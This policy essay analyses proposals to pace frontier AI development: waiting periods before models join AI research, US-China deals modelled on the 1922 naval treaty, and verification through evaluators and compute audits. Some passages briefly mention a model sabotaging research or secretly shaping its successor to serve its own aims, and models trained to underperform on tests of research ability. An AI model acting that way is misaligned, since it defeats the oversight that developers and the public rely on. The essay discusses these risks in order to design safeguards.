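These are medians of very wide distributions. Lifland also generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The pretraining delay has little effect because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, though he suspects that his model slightly underestimates the effect. The security work may well have been worth more than the days gained.

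### Limiting AI's part in research directly

A waiting period indirectly limits how capable an AI research assistant a developer may use. The AI Futures Project describes three stricter options. For AI research, companies could use only models that finished training some time ago (perhaps nine months), only models below a set level of capability, or no AI at all.

The effect of the nine-month waiting period depends on how fast AI is improving. If the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14 points a year, a nine-month-old model is on average about 10.5 points behind the newest. If that rate doubles, the gap grows to 21 points. At 14 points a year, a 14-day wait holds back only about half a point, much less than the uncertainty in a typical model's score. Progress comes in jumps, so a particular wait could hold back far more than that or almost nothing.

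Under a fixed capability limit, developers could use any model below the limit as soon as they finished it, but could not use a more capable model however long they waited. Once models reached the limit, AI would not speed up research any further, though people could still make progress. The drawback is that somebody has to measure each model, and a company could train its models to do badly on tests of research ability. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model briefly on research tasks. It would also consider raising the limit over time.

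Banning AI from research would break the loop completely, but it would be the hardest of the three to define. A strict ban would cover the programs that filter data and the assistants that complete lines of code, which companies have used for years. Based on the earlier calculation from METR's estimates, a ban might cut Anthropic's pace by 40% today, and by more as AI took over more of the work.

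All three options share some advantages over limits on the share of compute. They delay the point at which a model could sabotage the research or secretly shape its successor to serve its own aims. They could also give the public access to a new model before the developer uses it for research, so that people outside the company have time to notice problems. Anyone who doubts that AI will speed up research dramatically should also expect these options to cause little delay. However, the AI Futures Project objects to a rule based on the age of models, as it does to constant shares of compute, on the grounds that too much of the extra time comes early.

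Auditors would have to decide whether a given use of a model counts as AI research, which the AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do with practice. The group would prefer to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies used them to disguise other work. A ban without exemptions would also slow safety research while developers were supposed to be catching up on it. A wait of a few weeks would slow that research much less, so it is easier to justify without exemptions.

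### The complaint that 14 days is too short

Häggström assumes Anthropic will need six more generations to reach AI that it can no longer stop. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, so on his account Anthropic is offering humanity less than three months of delay. He says even six may be a gross overestimate. The 84-day total is also correct only if no progress happens during the waits. If researchers worked at half speed with older models, the delay would be only 42 days.

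He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that its competitors will do the same. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that.

Amodei answers that even a limited delay stops a new model from going straight to work on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Lifland, who is less critical than Häggström, wants a much longer wait but calls the effect of 14 days "non-negligible" and thinks the practice is worth having. His view seems fairer. Two weeks is little time for safety research, but Anthropic will learn whether its staff can keep a new model out of one kind of work while using it for others, and no one has yet shown that this can be done on a large scale.

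### The complaint that waiting gives up ground

Suppose two rival companies would each produce a generation of models every 90 days if neither waited, but one of them does wait. With older models doing 56% of the work, that company falls behind by about 24 days of progress a year if it waits 14 days each time, and by about 99 days if it waits 75. This helps explain why Amodei adopted the short wait unilaterally but wants the long one to be law, which would put every American developer under the same delay.

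A waiting period would not bind Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. Much of China's progress comes from American methods and from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, so slower American progress would slow China too. By these estimates, a wait that delays the most capable AI by up to five months would use up much of the lead, but not necessarily all of it.

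The group adds that American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a foreign government. Racing ahead might only give China a better model to steal, while going slower would leave time to improve security. American companies could also speed up again if China came close to taking the lead. This last reply is less reassuring, because the companies would abandon the waiting period when models were most capable and the danger presumably greatest.

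Amodei makes a similar case in the essay. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes his view as being that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Lifland doubts this will be enough. He thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an agreement with China. He would stop AI research as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate one. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the competition allowed.

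## Agreements between leaders and followers

An agreement with China would be between parties with different levels of capability, as would one between OpenAI and a start-up. For either agreement to last, each party must prefer it to racing, both when it signs and as their relative positions change. Whether they do depends largely on the kind of rule they choose.

### Three rules for unequal parties

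Suppose the leader is at level 10 and the follower at level 4. The levels could measure effective compute or any other quantity for which "twice as much" has a clear meaning, but not the capability indices. The negotiators could let both parties grow at the same percentage rate, set a common limit, or give them quotas in a fixed ratio.

| | Leader | Follower | Gap | Follower as a share of leader |
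|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Equal growth rates, after one doubling | 20 | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Common limit of 12, once both reach it | 12 | 12 | 0 | 100% |
| Fixed ratio of 5:3, with the leader at 20 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 60% |

Equal growth rates favor the leader. The ratio between the two parties' levels stays the same, but the absolute gap doubles each time the levels double. The leader's head start can also get longer in time. A follower that starts 1.32 doublings behind stays that far behind, which is about 8 months if levels double every six months and about 16 months if the rule slows both parties to one doubling a year. The follower will be most tempted to leave the agreement when it finds a faster method that the rule forbids, or when it fears that the widening gap will soon let the leader dictate to it.

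A common limit favors the follower because it lets the follower catch up. If each party doubles once a year until it reaches a limit of 12, the leader reaches it after 3 months and the follower after 19. The leader is most tempted to leave during the 16 months in between, while it still has a lead to protect. Once the two are level, the follower can't gain any more on the leader, and only its fear of the danger keeps it in the agreement.

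A fixed ratio can preserve the leader's advantage or narrow it. If the leader is now at 10 and the follower at 4, quotas of 5:2 would keep them there, while 5:3 would let the follower rise to 6 as the leader stayed at 10. The follower is tempted to leave the agreement once it has filled its quota and could easily build more.

### When both would sign

Each party compares each rule with what it expects from a race. Suppose the benefits of AI total 100, the parties share them in proportion to their levels, and a catastrophe would destroy everything. In a race, the leader expects to pull further ahead and take 80% of the benefits, but the chance of catastrophe is 30%. Each rule lowers that chance to 10%.

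| | Leader's share | Value to leader | Value to follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 80% | 56 | 14 |
| Equal growth rates | 71% | 64.3 | 25.7 |
| Fixed ratio of 5:3 | 62.5% | 56.3 | 33.8 |
| Common limit | 50% | 45 | 45 |

The follower would agree to any of these rules. The leader would agree to equal growth rates and, narrowly, to the 5:3 ratio, but the common limit would leave it 11 worse off than racing. It might still accept the common limit if the follower paid it at least 11, so compensation can go from the weaker party to the stronger.

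Now suppose the follower is catching up, and the leader expects only 60% of the benefits from a race. Racing is then worth 42 to the leader and 28 to the follower. The leader would accept the common limit, and the follower would refuse equal growth rates. Forecasts of the race therefore matter as much as present positions. The forecasts for the United States and China conflict. The AI Futures Project expects America's advantage in chips to widen its lead, but Anthropic warned in July 2026 that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorized distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

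The shared danger makes a deal possible. If neither party saw any danger, no rule in this example could leave both better off than racing would, because any gain for one would be a loss for the other.

### The naval quotas of 1922

Great powers once agreed to a fixed ratio for their most important weapon. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each and Japan to 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 each. The five countries also agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years.

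Japan had wanted 70% of the American figure, which its naval planners considered the minimum for defending home waters. It accepted 60% for several reasons. The navy was taking almost a third of the government's budget, and the United States could build far more ships if the race went on. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 ships, half of them still under construction. The United States and Britain also promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, so an American fleet would have had to fight far from a secure port. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams and knew that its government would accept 60% in the end.

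Naval competition then moved into ships outside the quotas. The treaty limited a cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on how many a country could build. Japan completed twelve heavy cruisers by 1932. It also put money into better torpedoes and long-range aircraft, which the tonnage limits did not cover. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on cruisers, but the London treaty of 1930 limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

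By then many Japanese officers saw the ratio as a humiliation. A nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted the London treaty, and opponents of the quotas gradually took over the navy's leadership. In 1934 Congress authorized the US Navy to build up to its full quota, which threatened the advantage Japan had held while America built less than it was allowed. Japan asked the other powers to replace the ratio with a common upper limit, but they refused because they had several oceans to defend. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty. It had already begun designing battleships of more than 60,000 tons, though the treaty's limit was 35,000.

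The ratio limited the battleship race for about fourteen years, despite the violations that Downs and colleagues describe. Japan signed when it expected to do worse without a treaty, and left when its leaders no longer expected that. The follower in the example above behaves in much the same way.

### Why AI is harder to divide than battleships

Two navies with the same tonnage were roughly comparable, but better methods can cancel a quota on compute very quickly. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a party with three-fifths of its rival's compute draws level once its methods are

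ln(5/3) / ln 6 ≈ 0.29 years,

or about three and a half months, ahead. Chinese companies already have practice at this. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes how they made up for a shortage of chips with better engineering, including models that use only part of their network for each token. A compute quota would therefore restrict them less than it seems to.

The two years' notice Japan gave left the other navies time to respond, since a battleship took several years to build. At the recent rate, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would double six times in two years, a 64-fold increase. A party that breaks an AI quota can also use the extra capability to get further ahead, whereas an extra battleship doesn't help a navy build the next one faster.

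Distance helped Japan accept a fleet limited to 60% of American tonnage, because a fleet that size could be enough for fighting close to home. AI has no obvious equivalent of this advantage. A country with weaker AI might still protect itself with a nuclear deterrent or well-secured computers, but it has to trust that these will keep working against AI systems nobody has seen yet.

In one respect, AI quotas are easier to agree on than the naval quotas of the 1920s were. A country that won the naval race had little to fear from its own battleships. If both governments believe that uncontrolled AI could destroy the winner too, they have an additional reason to accept quotas.

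### The lead as a limit on slowing down

Amodei thinks that if China signs no agreement, American companies can slow down only by the length of their lead. In the passage Berkowitz quotes, Amodei warns that slowing down any more would let projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead and create a serious national security risk.

The size of their lead limits how much American companies can delay their progress before China catches up. Suppose the lead is six months, China continues at full speed, and American companies go at half speed. They lose half a month of progress every month, so China catches up after a year. If they went at 80% of full speed, China would catch up after 30 months. Either way, they would have delayed their own progress by six months in total.

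Epoch AI reported in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, which fits the AI Futures Project's estimate of four to eight months. These figures come from public models, and the real lead may be longer because American companies have stronger models they haven't released. The lead could also disappear suddenly if China stole one of those models.

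American companies could delay more without losing their lead if China depends on their progress. The AI Futures Project's estimates suggest that China would need a year to close a six-month lead if American companies stopped, which would mean progressing at half its normal speed with nothing new to copy. If China went at three-quarters speed while American companies went at half speed, the lead would last two years, delaying American progress by twelve months.

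Amodei hoped that slowing down would gain "an extra year or two". By these estimates, his own constraint allows about half a year, perhaps a year with luck, unless China also slows down or the lead grows. He wants to lengthen the lead with export controls. Anthropic describes the democracies' lead in compute as substantial and attributes it to those controls and to American and allied innovation.

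Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is, and how long it will last. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances still matter. A country six months behind in coding models could be well ahead in building robots, and a single number for the lead hides this.

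Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules affect the race so little that it isn't clear which side they help. That is plausible for rules about testing and disclosure, but much less so for a pacing rule, which has to slow developers down to have any effect.

### What China has said

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The foreign ministry responded more mildly, asking countries to work together on AI and avoid fear-mongering, confrontation and cutthroat competition (*China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI*, 2026).

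The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, also gathered objections from Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said Amodei accepts that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation but asks for restrictions that would slow China and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with China's open models.

Xiang has found the weakest point in the plan. Export controls give American companies more time to slow down alone, but they also make China less willing to sign an agreement. A Chinese official who reads both halves of Amodei's third step could reasonably conclude that the United States is asking for restraint now while seeking superiority later.

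Chinese leaders have not said they would accept second place. Xi Jinping has urged the country to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, which quotes him, argues that China treats AI as a means to economic and other ends and that its leading developers care less about artificial general intelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, however, said in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. Zhipu promised in Seoul to keep risks below thresholds of its own choosing, but neither that promise nor the other statements cited here included an offer to slow down.

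Some Americans doubt that China would keep a promise. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* rates China's willingness to make robust commitments on AI safety, and to abide by them, as low. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts a meeting in Beijing where its writer mentioned that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade to build nuclear coordination, and was told that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". One remark proves little about policy, but a follower would naturally worry that accepting limits at an opponent's request could end badly for it.

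### What the September state visit produced

American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations just before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress proposed that the two governments use the September dialogue to discuss pacing, define urgent safety concerns and share research.

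The visit, from 23 to 25 September, produced something more modest. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) has AI in seventh place, just before the arrival of two pandas in Atlanta. The two countries agreed to:

- hold a China-U.S. AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November;
- set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

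ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US-China dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, nobody had announced who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*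 (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the talks next address what developers must do before they release a system.

None of this limits how fast either country may develop frontier AI. Amodei praised the incident channel in his second essay. Neither country currently has to act on what it hears through the channel, but it could become useful if the two ever agreed to a conditional pause, because each would need to learn quickly of a dangerous result in the other.

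### What could pay for restraint

Advanced chips are the concession China has most obviously wanted. They drew close attention at the May 2026 summit in Beijing, according to Fudan University. But Trump had already allowed some sales of advanced AI chips in December 2025, apparently without receiving anything in return, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted. Chips also lose value as a concession over time, because China is determined to build its own supply chain.

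*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, published in AI Frontiers, proposes that the United States tie the quality of the chips it exports to the performance of those China makes, so that American companies keep a constant advantage in compute. This would work something like a fixed ratio. A similar rule could set the quantity of chips sold. Suppose American companies add 10 units of compute a year, Chinese factories produce 2, and the governments have agreed on a ratio of 5:2. The United States would sell China 2 units. If Chinese production rose to 3, sales would fall to 1. Both countries would have to know how many chips China makes, and China would gain nothing from making more unless its factories could produce more than 4 units.

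Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently second, so the United States must be ready to threaten to use trade to throttle China's progress. In the earlier example, a follower that expects 40% of the benefits from a race refuses equal growth rates, because racing is worth 28 to it and the deal 25.7. If throttling would cut its share to 20%, racing would be worth 14 and the follower would prefer the deal. However, Japan's experience suggests that a follower that signs because it has no better choice will leave when it gets one. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group describes the American options as trading its technology controls or enforcing them firmly, and expects something in the middle.

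Giving the follower access to its models costs the leader less than giving it chips, and the leader can withdraw that access. The follower could use the models for medicine or business while its own developers held back. But the leader would worry about distillation, and the follower would worry about depending on a supplier that could cut it off. The leader could avoid both problems by instead paying a share of its AI revenue into a fund for the other parties, although that promise is hard to enforce once the leader is much stronger.

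A say over later systems may matter more to a follower than any of these. If nobody can raise the common limit without the follower's consent, it no longer has to fear what the leader will build next. This delays the leader, since the follower can refuse consent until it has caught up. A vote also needs a means of enforcement, because a leader strong enough to ignore the result may do so.

### The deal in Plan A

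The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", combines several of these payments. The scenario is a recommendation and not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, the deal has these main parts:

- Each country declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models.
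- After long negotiations, training resumes under "total research transparency". Frontier companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but do not release the models for download.
- If one country dislikes what another is doing, they discuss it and may agree to ban it.
- China builds its new data centers in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, each country can expect its rival to seize them, so it will destroy its own chips first.

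In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China would sign a pacing agreement because it is behind the United States, which has a significant lead in 2029 and a compute advantage that will widen it. The AI Futures Project expects the strongest opposition from the leading American companies, which would miss out on the power they were about to gain.

Sharing methods would greatly reduce the leader's advantage. Suppose the leader's level of 10 comes from 5 units of compute and methods twice as good as the follower's, while the follower has 4 units of compute. If both use the better methods, the leader stays at 10 and the follower rises to 8. The leader's share of the benefits falls to 56%, which is worth 50 after allowing for a 10% chance of catastrophe. A leader that expects to get 80% of the benefits from a race that avoids catastrophe would accept this only if it put the chance of catastrophe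 in a race at 37.5% or more.

Even with the slowdown in Plan A, the economy would roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance of a great future at 95% if governments carry out the plan well for ten years, 50% with harsh compute caps that make no exception for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. These are the personal guesses of one of the plan's authors, but they show how much he expects from transparency. *Total research transparency would be nice* also treats transparency as central to the plan, because governments could then see the actual research when deciding on rules.

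In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman notes that the plan's authors individually give it a 3–15% chance of happening. They also estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6% a year if the risk is constant. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs. He adds that terms generous enough to attract China would repel Washington, and vice versa.

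*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan is only half a deal because it explains in detail how to make compute visible but gives no procedure for reaching decisions. This omission matters most to the follower. If China can see American research but has no vote on it, "perhaps agree to ban it" means that the United States can refuse a ban.

Daniel Kokotajlo, executive director of the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare that he partly regrets that so little happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks serious American regulation should come first, because a country that already follows a good version of the rules at home is more likely to get others to join. This seems right, as long as the regulation doesn't eliminate the American lead before the talks begin.

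### Start-ups, open models and companies that are behind

Companies that are behind when an agreement begins face the same choice as China between a joint pause and a common limit, but they have less money to get through a pause. A start-up with $300 million that spends $25 million a month would use up half its money during a six-month pause, while a leader can cover its costs with revenue from its existing models. A common limit is easier on the start-up because only companies near the limit have to stop.

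Drafters could exempt small developers from a limit on growth. Suppose companies above level 8 may grow at most 1.5-fold a year, the leader is at 10, and a start-up at level 1 triples every year. The start-up reaches 8 in just under two years, when the leader is at about 21.5. Both then grow at the same rate, so the start-up stays at 37% of the leader's level, compared with 10% if it had not been exempt. However, a large company could exploit the threshold, as navies did with cruisers, by funding several start-ups just below it and buying their results. To prevent this, drafters would have to count companies under common control, or with shared research, as one.

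Open-weight developers are a harder case, because each model they release gives the same capabilities to everyone who downloads it, including people outside the agreement. The AI Futures Project advises against releasing frontier models this way. It fears that terrorists could remove the safeguards and a secret project could start from a downloaded model and reach superintelligence very quickly. In its default scenario, only two months separate AI that outperforms top experts from superintelligence. Open-weight developers would lose much of their business under a ban, and several of the strongest are Chinese. A compromise would let them publish a model once the frontier had moved a set distance beyond it, though they would wait longer if the frontier moved more slowly.

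Some companies will refuse to join, as Zuckerberg's opposition suggests Meta might. France and Italy similarly declined the London treaty of 1930's limits on cruisers and smaller ships. The United States, Britain and Japan accepted those limits, with a clause that let each of them build more if an outsider's new ships threatened its security. AI companies could copy that clause to make signing less risky for the leader, but any outsider with enough chips could then end the agreement for everyone by speeding up.

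## Checking that the parties comply

The London treaty's escape clause depended on each navy knowing about the others' new ships. A cruiser took years to build, in a shipyard that foreign diplomats could watch. A finished AI model fits on a few hard drives, and its developer can use it for months before anyone outside hears of it. Whether an agreement enforces itself depends heavily on how soon the other parties would discover a breach, so drafters need to know what traces a breach would leave.

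### What an inspector would have to see

This table ranks the rules from hardest to easiest to break in secret. The ranking is a judgment, and good access to a company could change it.

| Rule | What an inspector must observe | How easily a party could hide a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on chips or their growth | The number, type and location of chips, and the power they use | Hard, if the breach is large |
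| Ceiling on one training run | Which chips worked on which model, and for how long | Hard at a declared site, easy at an unknown one |
| Waiting period | When the developer finished each model, and every internal use of it since | Fairly hard if the logs are complete |
| Ceiling on the share of compute | Every job on every chip, and its purpose | Fairly easy |
| Common limit | Every model, including unfinished ones, and its results on secret test questions | Easy |
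| Conditional pause | The same, plus the result of every safety test the developer runs itself | Easiest, until the pause begins |

Verification starts with chips because they are physical objects that use a lot of electricity. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. The power lines and cooling equipment for a site that size are visible in satellite images. A ceiling on training runs is harder to check because owning the chips is legal, so inspectors have to find out what the chips are being used for.

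To check compliance with a waiting period, inspectors use logs to establish whether anyone has used a certain model for a certain kind of work. A breach worth committing would probably involve many researchers for several weeks. To check a share ceiling, inspectors need the same logs and must also judge the purpose of each job, which honest people can disagree about.

Under a common limit, testers can examine only the models they know about, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the test. A conditional pause has a further problem, because the company running a safety test learns the result first and may be the only one to learn it. Compliance is easier to check once a pause has begun, because inspectors know which activity has to stop.

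An inspector outside a company could check only chip ceilings, the first row of the table, with much confidence. This is a problem because chip ceilings track capability less closely than any of the other rules. Checking those requires someone inside the company.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any pacing commitment. Besides checking a company's promises, they would report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compares them to bank supervisors, who in the United States can demand a bank's records. Most of what these supervisors find stays confidential, and their presence doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix the problems. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

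Anthropic began to act on Amodei's promise within about a month. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests can go wrong, own no shares in the company they assess, and don't depend on it financially.

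EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given the six employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, but can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

METR had already been working inside Anthropic since 12 August to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny, the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models, mostly for analyzing data. A team that size could hardly check everything a frontier developer does, but it might be enough to check a single well-defined promise.

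According to METR's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic shared data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, internal models' scores, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. But it did learn when each model became available to most employees, which is one of the dates an inspector would need to enforce a waiting period.

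### What METR could publish

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the November assessment. METR had the right to disclose that information had been removed and to say whether a finding depended on it, and it did both. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the information it removed was confidential and could speed up other developers. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

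AP (2026) reported the doubled pace the same day, but readers could not see most of what had persuaded METR. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which matters a lot for predicting whether progress will keep accelerating. Brinsa reports that METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning and said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details could show other labs how to go faster.

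The situation had looked better a year earlier, when METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found the redactions justified on balance. But those redactions were to Anthropic's own report, whereas in November 2026 the company removed parts of its evaluator's report.

Even so, because METR had read both Anthropic's public statement and its private report, outsiders learned of a difference they would not otherwise have known about. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement wasn't false, but it placed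 Anthropic below a threshold in its own safety policy.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions. An evaluator mainly worried about being invited back would probably have criticized the report more gently.

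Secrecy may be less of a problem for checking a pacing rule than for assessing risk. To show that a company kept a 75-day wait, METR would need to publish only two dates and a statement that it found no forbidden use in between. That would reveal almost nothing about how the company trains its models. A judgment that a model is safe enough for training to resume is much harder to justify in public without revealing how the company trains it.

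Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to discuss verification, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. She wants outsiders to devote more of their effort to producing evidence. Her point about vagueness is a fair criticism of most safety policies and a good argument for numerical rules.

The other leading developers are moving more slowly. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the six companies that had signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal monitoring team by 31 December. By 31 January they should have minimum internal standards for safety controls, and they aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance. These pledges are voluntary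 and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. An auditor who visits once a year would also be of little use against a breach that lasts three months.

### Employees who talk to evaluators

Evaluators learn much of what matters from talking with staff. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

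The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak says he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. According to the three researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. The researchers fear that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

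Outsiders can't tell who is right, since OpenAI has not said what the three shared or which policy they broke. A company needs to protect its secrets, and someone can break a confidentiality rule for good reasons. But other employees will have noticed that three people who dealt with outsiders on safety lost their jobs, and some will be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

A small calculation shows why this matters for a pacing rule. Suppose 200 people know about a breach, and each has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in any month. The chance that somebody reports it in a given month is

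1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%,

so the breach stays hidden for about five and a half months on average. If fear of dismissal halves each person's chance of reporting, the average rises to ten and a half months. If only 20 people know, it is over four years at the original rate. A rule that takes a large team to break is therefore much safer than one that a few executives can break by themselves. An agreement could also protect employees who report to the evaluator, by stating in advance what they may share and with whom.

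### Auditing a company's computing power

Dean and Larsen's four-step plan for checking a limit on the share of compute is the most detailed plan for checking any single rule.

The company first logs every job its chips run. Each entry records the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the company also keeps the code and datasets, with a pointer to any further jobs or AI agents the job started. For jobs that run a finished model, it records which model, so the log could also help enforce a waiting period.

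Next, the company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and sorts the jobs by purpose, partly with AI and partly by hand. Capabilities work is hard to define, but Dean and Larsen think the exact boundary matters little as long as no permitted work greatly improves capability.

The company then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimate of its own error rate, and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 projects that it has classed as harmless, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of that compute were really going to capabilities work, the chance that at least one such project appeared in the sample would be

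1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%.

If the hidden part were only a hundredth, the chance of a misclassified project appearing in any one report would fall to 26%, but with 26 reports a year, one would almost certainly appear eventually. Someone would still have to recognize it from the company's own description.

Finally, an outside auditor verifies the figures. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish them where a false statement has legal consequences, first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later in their financial reports. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the figures themselves to avoid signing false ones.

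Dean and Larsen don't think these steps are enough against a company determined to cheat. It could keep incomplete records, run work on somebody else's chips, or put capabilities work in the wrong category. Auditors also can't read exchanges with customers who pay for privacy, because the company keeps no transcripts of them. Dean and Larsen estimate that additional measures could limit the audit's error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to deceive the auditor.

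A 6% error matters more when the limit is stricter. If the error is 6% of all the company's compute, a company cheating under a 20% ceiling could devote 26% to capabilities. By the formula that Tadepalli uses, its software would then improve about 12% faster than the rule intended. Under the AI Futures Project's 5% ceiling, it could devote 11%, and its software would improve about 43% faster than intended. The audit therefore seems accurate enough for a moderate slowdown but not for a near-total halt.

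All this requires a company to open its records to an auditor that its rivals also trust. American companies could probably agree on one, but the American and Chinese governments would have much more trouble finding one that both would admit.

### Watching another country's chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of advanced chips. One layer relies on security features inside the chips, and two rely on separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs.

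Several layers together can be strong even if each is weak. If each had a 40% chance of catching a breach and they failed independently, all six together would catch it with a probability of

1 − 0.6^6 ≈ 95%.

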